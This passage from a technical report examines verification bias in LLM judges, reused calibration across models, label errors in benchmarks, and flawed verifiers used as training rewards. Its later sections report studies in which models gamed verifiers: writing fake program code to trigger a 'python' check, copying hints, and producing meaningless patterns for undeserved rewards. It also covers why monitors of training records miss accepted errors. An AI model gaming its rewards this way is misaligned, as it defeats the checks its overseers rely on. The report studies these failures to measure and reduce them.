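The corrected estimate is too high when prevalence is below about 4.3% and too low when it is above that. When harm is rare, most of A's flags are false alarms. The resolved specificity accounts for only half of them, so the formula counts the rest as harmful messages. When harm is common, missed messages affect the estimate more, and correcting with the resolved sensitivity adds back too few of them. At 10% prevalence, A's uncorrected count is closer to the truth than the corrected one.

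Changes over time also look too small. A rise from 2% to 10% appears as a rise from 2.6% to 8.5%, which is about a quarter smaller. Every difference between two months or two groups is multiplied by A's true J divided by its resolved J (0.68 / 0.91, or about 0.75), as long as A's error rates are the same in both.

The team can't detect the error from the confidence interval either. Suppose the team has 10,000 new messages, of which 10% are harmful, and treats all 10,000 labels in the old dataset as calibration data. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives an interval of about 7.9% to 9.3%, which excludes the true 10%. If the team had instead estimated A's accuracy with the audit of 1,454 reviews described earlier, the interval would be roughly 8% to 12%.

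### Reusing one calibration for several models

Human labels are expensive, so a team that compares several models may measure its judge's accuracy on only one model's answers and apply the figures to all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this shortcut on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of two smaller models without their final answers and decided whether it led to the right option. The answer key showed whether each model was right.

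In biology, Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B was right 71.8% of the time, so Gemma led by 4.8 points. Fiedler measured the judges' accuracy on Qwen's answers and used it to correct both models' scores.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with Qwen's calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
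| Corrected with separate calibrations | −0.2 | −6.6 |

With Qwen's calibration, both 95% intervals lay entirely below zero, so an analyst would have confidently concluded that the better model was worse. This happened because Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma's. When two models share a calibration, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. J was about 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so the correction kept the raw gap's wrong sign and made the gap about 2.6 times as large.

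Separate calibrations didn't fix the comparison. With Mistral Large, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points because J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09. A version of prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model got the direction right but estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points.

Fiedler recommends that teams report J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before they trust a shared calibration. These checks can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance and the two models were practically tied, yet the shared calibration put Gemma significantly behind with both judges.

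### How calibration reuse and verification bias combine

Fiedler's calibration figures were accurate for Qwen's answers, but applying them to Gemma's caused the error. Verification bias makes calibration figures wrong even for the data used to calculate them. A team can have both problems, and verification bias can hide the error caused by applying one model's figures to another model's answers.

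Suppose judges A and B screen 10,000 messages from each of two chatbots. Ten percent of chatbot X's messages are harmful, and the judges treat these as in the running example. Twelve percent of chatbot Y's messages are harmful, but these are subtler. Each judge catches half of them, and both judges miss the same 40%. The judges treat benign messages as before.

| | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
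| Truly harmful | 10% | 12% |
| A flags | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| A's true sensitivity | 70% | 50% |
| A's resolved sensitivity | 89% | 85% |
| Corrected with X's true figures | 10.0% | 8.5% |
| Corrected with each chatbot's own resolved figures | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| Corrected with each chatbot's own true figures | 10.0% | 12.0% |

Using X's true figures for both chatbots makes Y look safer, which is Fiedler's problem. The usual remedy is to calibrate separately for each chatbot, but Y still looks safer if humans review only the disagreements. The check on J also fails, because A's true J is 0.68 on X and 0.48 on Y, while the resolved values are 0.88 and 0.84. B also misses most of the extra harmful messages that A misses on Y, so no human sees them. An audit sample for each chatbot would reveal the difference in J.

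### Benchmarks that reward the annotators' mistakes

Shared errors in a benchmark's labels can also change the ranking of models that took no part in the labelling. With the 138 wrong labels in the running example, a perfect model would score 98.62%, slightly below judge A's 98.82%. Its measured sensitivity would be far lower than A's, 62% against 92%, because it correctly clears the 98 benign messages that the dataset labels harmful.

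Any model that scores above 98.62% on this benchmark must have repeated some of the annotators' errors. With yes-or-no labels, the wrong ones can raise or lower a model's score by up to 1.38 points, so two models less than 2.8 points apart could swap ranks. Kohli's nine judges made 29 shared errors on 1,000 sentence pairs, and a benchmark with those labels could misstate the gap between two outside models by up to 5.8 points. Models whose errors resemble the annotators', such as later versions from the same developer, are the most likely to benefit.

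*iWorld-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate interactive video, used three AI models to check the labels of about 330,000 clips. It accepted the 81.4% of clips that all three models approved, with a manual spot check, and sent the rest to humans. The paper argues that this makes the benchmark less likely to favour one model's style of annotation. That seems right for a single model's quirks, which would cause disagreement, but a bias shared by all three would remain in the accepted labels, where a 1% error rate would mean about 2,700 wrong clips. Humans also reviewed the 0.5% of clips that all three models rejected, a step many pipelines skip, and people curated the final subset by hand.

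### Verifiers as training rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each question and a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer, that answer becomes more common, whereas the same mistake on a benchmark only distorts a score.

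Shared errors can enter this process through the verifier's training data. Liu and colleagues propose their verifier, CompassVerifier, as a source of rewards, and they trained it partly on DeepSeek-V3's unreviewed verdicts. They knew some of these labels might be wrong, so they added training examples based on mistakes that experts had found in 5,000 manually checked samples.

A wrong reward does more harm if the model can learn to trigger it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. If the errors are random, the average reward for right answers exceeds that for wrong ones by 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, which is J. Training can still work when J is small. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training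 with correct rewards.

Errors that follow a pattern can be much worse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a deliberately flawed verifier. When it rejected some correct answers, such as those in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and training only slowed down. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write fake program code with made-up output. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. Egashira and colleagues found that a low initial false-positive rate didn't prevent such a collapse.

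Some wrongly accepted answers do little harm. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, incomplete program tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems, and the model didn't learn to exploit the tests over 800 steps. Errors that AI judges share are still a concern because they tend to recur on similar answers, so a model is more likely to find them than random errors.

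### Why the training record can't reveal accepted errors

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a result closely related to the central problem of disagreement-only review. Suppose a verifier never rejects a right answer but accepts some wrong ones. The record of prompts, answers, rewards and model updates would be identical if every accepted answer were right, so no monitor that uses only this record can detect the accepted errors, and no method based on it can be guaranteed to reduce them without also making right answers rarer. The proof doesn't cover a monitor with outside evidence about correctness, such as a human label.

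They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

Moya and colleagues then audited accepted answers and adjusted training to make the errors they found less likely, while leaving the verifier's push towards acceptance unchanged. Accuracy was 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. The errors in this task were unusually easy to find and correct, because the model only had to stop copying the hint. Auditing a quarter may not be enough when errors are rarer or more varied.

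Some methods go further and use agreement itself as the reward. The model answers each question many times, and answers that match the majority are rewarded. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority and so earned no reward. This protection disappears as the answers become more alike. In another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the measured reward kept rising. In a third study, getting true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems deliberately. A targeted sample may therefore be better for training, even though a random one is better for measuring errors.

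### Measured error rates and their reference labels

Published error rates for verifiers are hard to compare because their denominators and reference labels differ. The table includes three individual studies: *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026), *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The last two rows come from the survey.

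| Source | Verifier | Result | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, He and colleagues | Public tests for program code | Accepts 9–18% of wrong answers; 20–67% of accepted answers are wrong | Benchmarks' own ground truth |
| Xu, He and colleagues | Model checking its own olympiad answers | Accepts 88–91% of wrong answers; 44–46% of accepted answers are wrong | Benchmark's own ground truth |
| Huang and colleagues | Rule-based mathematics checkers | Under 1% of accepted answers are wrong; rejects 14% of right answers | GPT-4o, compared with humans on 1,000 items |
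| Xu, Li and colleagues | Rule-based mathematics checker | 38.5% of rejected answers are right | Two models agreeing; humans checked 200 |
| Gupta and Joshi | Weak AI judge, medical criteria | 10.3% false positives, 6.8% false negatives | Panel of leading models |
| Gupta and Joshi | AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% false positives, 39.2% false negatives | Wrong answers made artificially |

The error rate in the first row depends heavily on the denominator. On TACO, a set of programming problems, the tests accepted only 12% of the wrong programs that Qwen3-4B wrote, but 64.5% of the accepted programs were wrong because the model rarely solved a problem. Training rewards accepted programs, so the 64.5% figure is the share of rewarded programs that were wrong.

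The 38.5% in *TinyV* is a share of 226,000 answers that the rule-based checker rejected, although the abstract presents it as a share of all the model's answers. Xu, Li and colleagues counted a rejected answer as right only if two models both accepted it. Humans confirmed 199 of 200 of these, so those labels are rarely wrong. Humans checked none of the answers that either model rejected, and some of those may also be right. Nobody rechecked the answers that the rule-based checker accepted, so the study can't give a false-positive rate.

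GPT-4o is a reasonable reference for rule-based checkers, since a program that compares formulas probably makes different mistakes from GPT-4o. It is a weaker reference for other AI verifiers, which may share its mistakes. The medical judge raises the same concern, because the survey's figures count any mistake it shares with the panel as correct. Artificial errors may be easier to spot than the errors a model makes in training.

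A verifier that scores better on a fixed test set can still give worse rewards in training. Huang and colleagues trained a small verifier to recognise right answers that the rules had rejected. Its average precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But the model trained on its rewards learned to get undeserved rewards by producing meaningless patterns, and that model's best average score was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% when the verifier didn't have this extra training.

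Verification bias makes it harder to choose a judge for training. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, and training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If half of all items are positive, judge A's true accuracy is 84% and its resolved accuracy is 94.5%. A team that relied on the resolved figure would wrongly place A above the 92% mark.

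Xu, He and colleagues avoid relying on accepted answers by training only on rejections. Their method makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. After this training, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 52.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts across five benchmarks, compared with 48.9% after ordinary training and 46.9% before any training. The method works only if rejections are reliable. Failed program tests are reliable evidence of an error, but the rule-based checker in *TinyV* would have penalised tens of thousands of correct answers.
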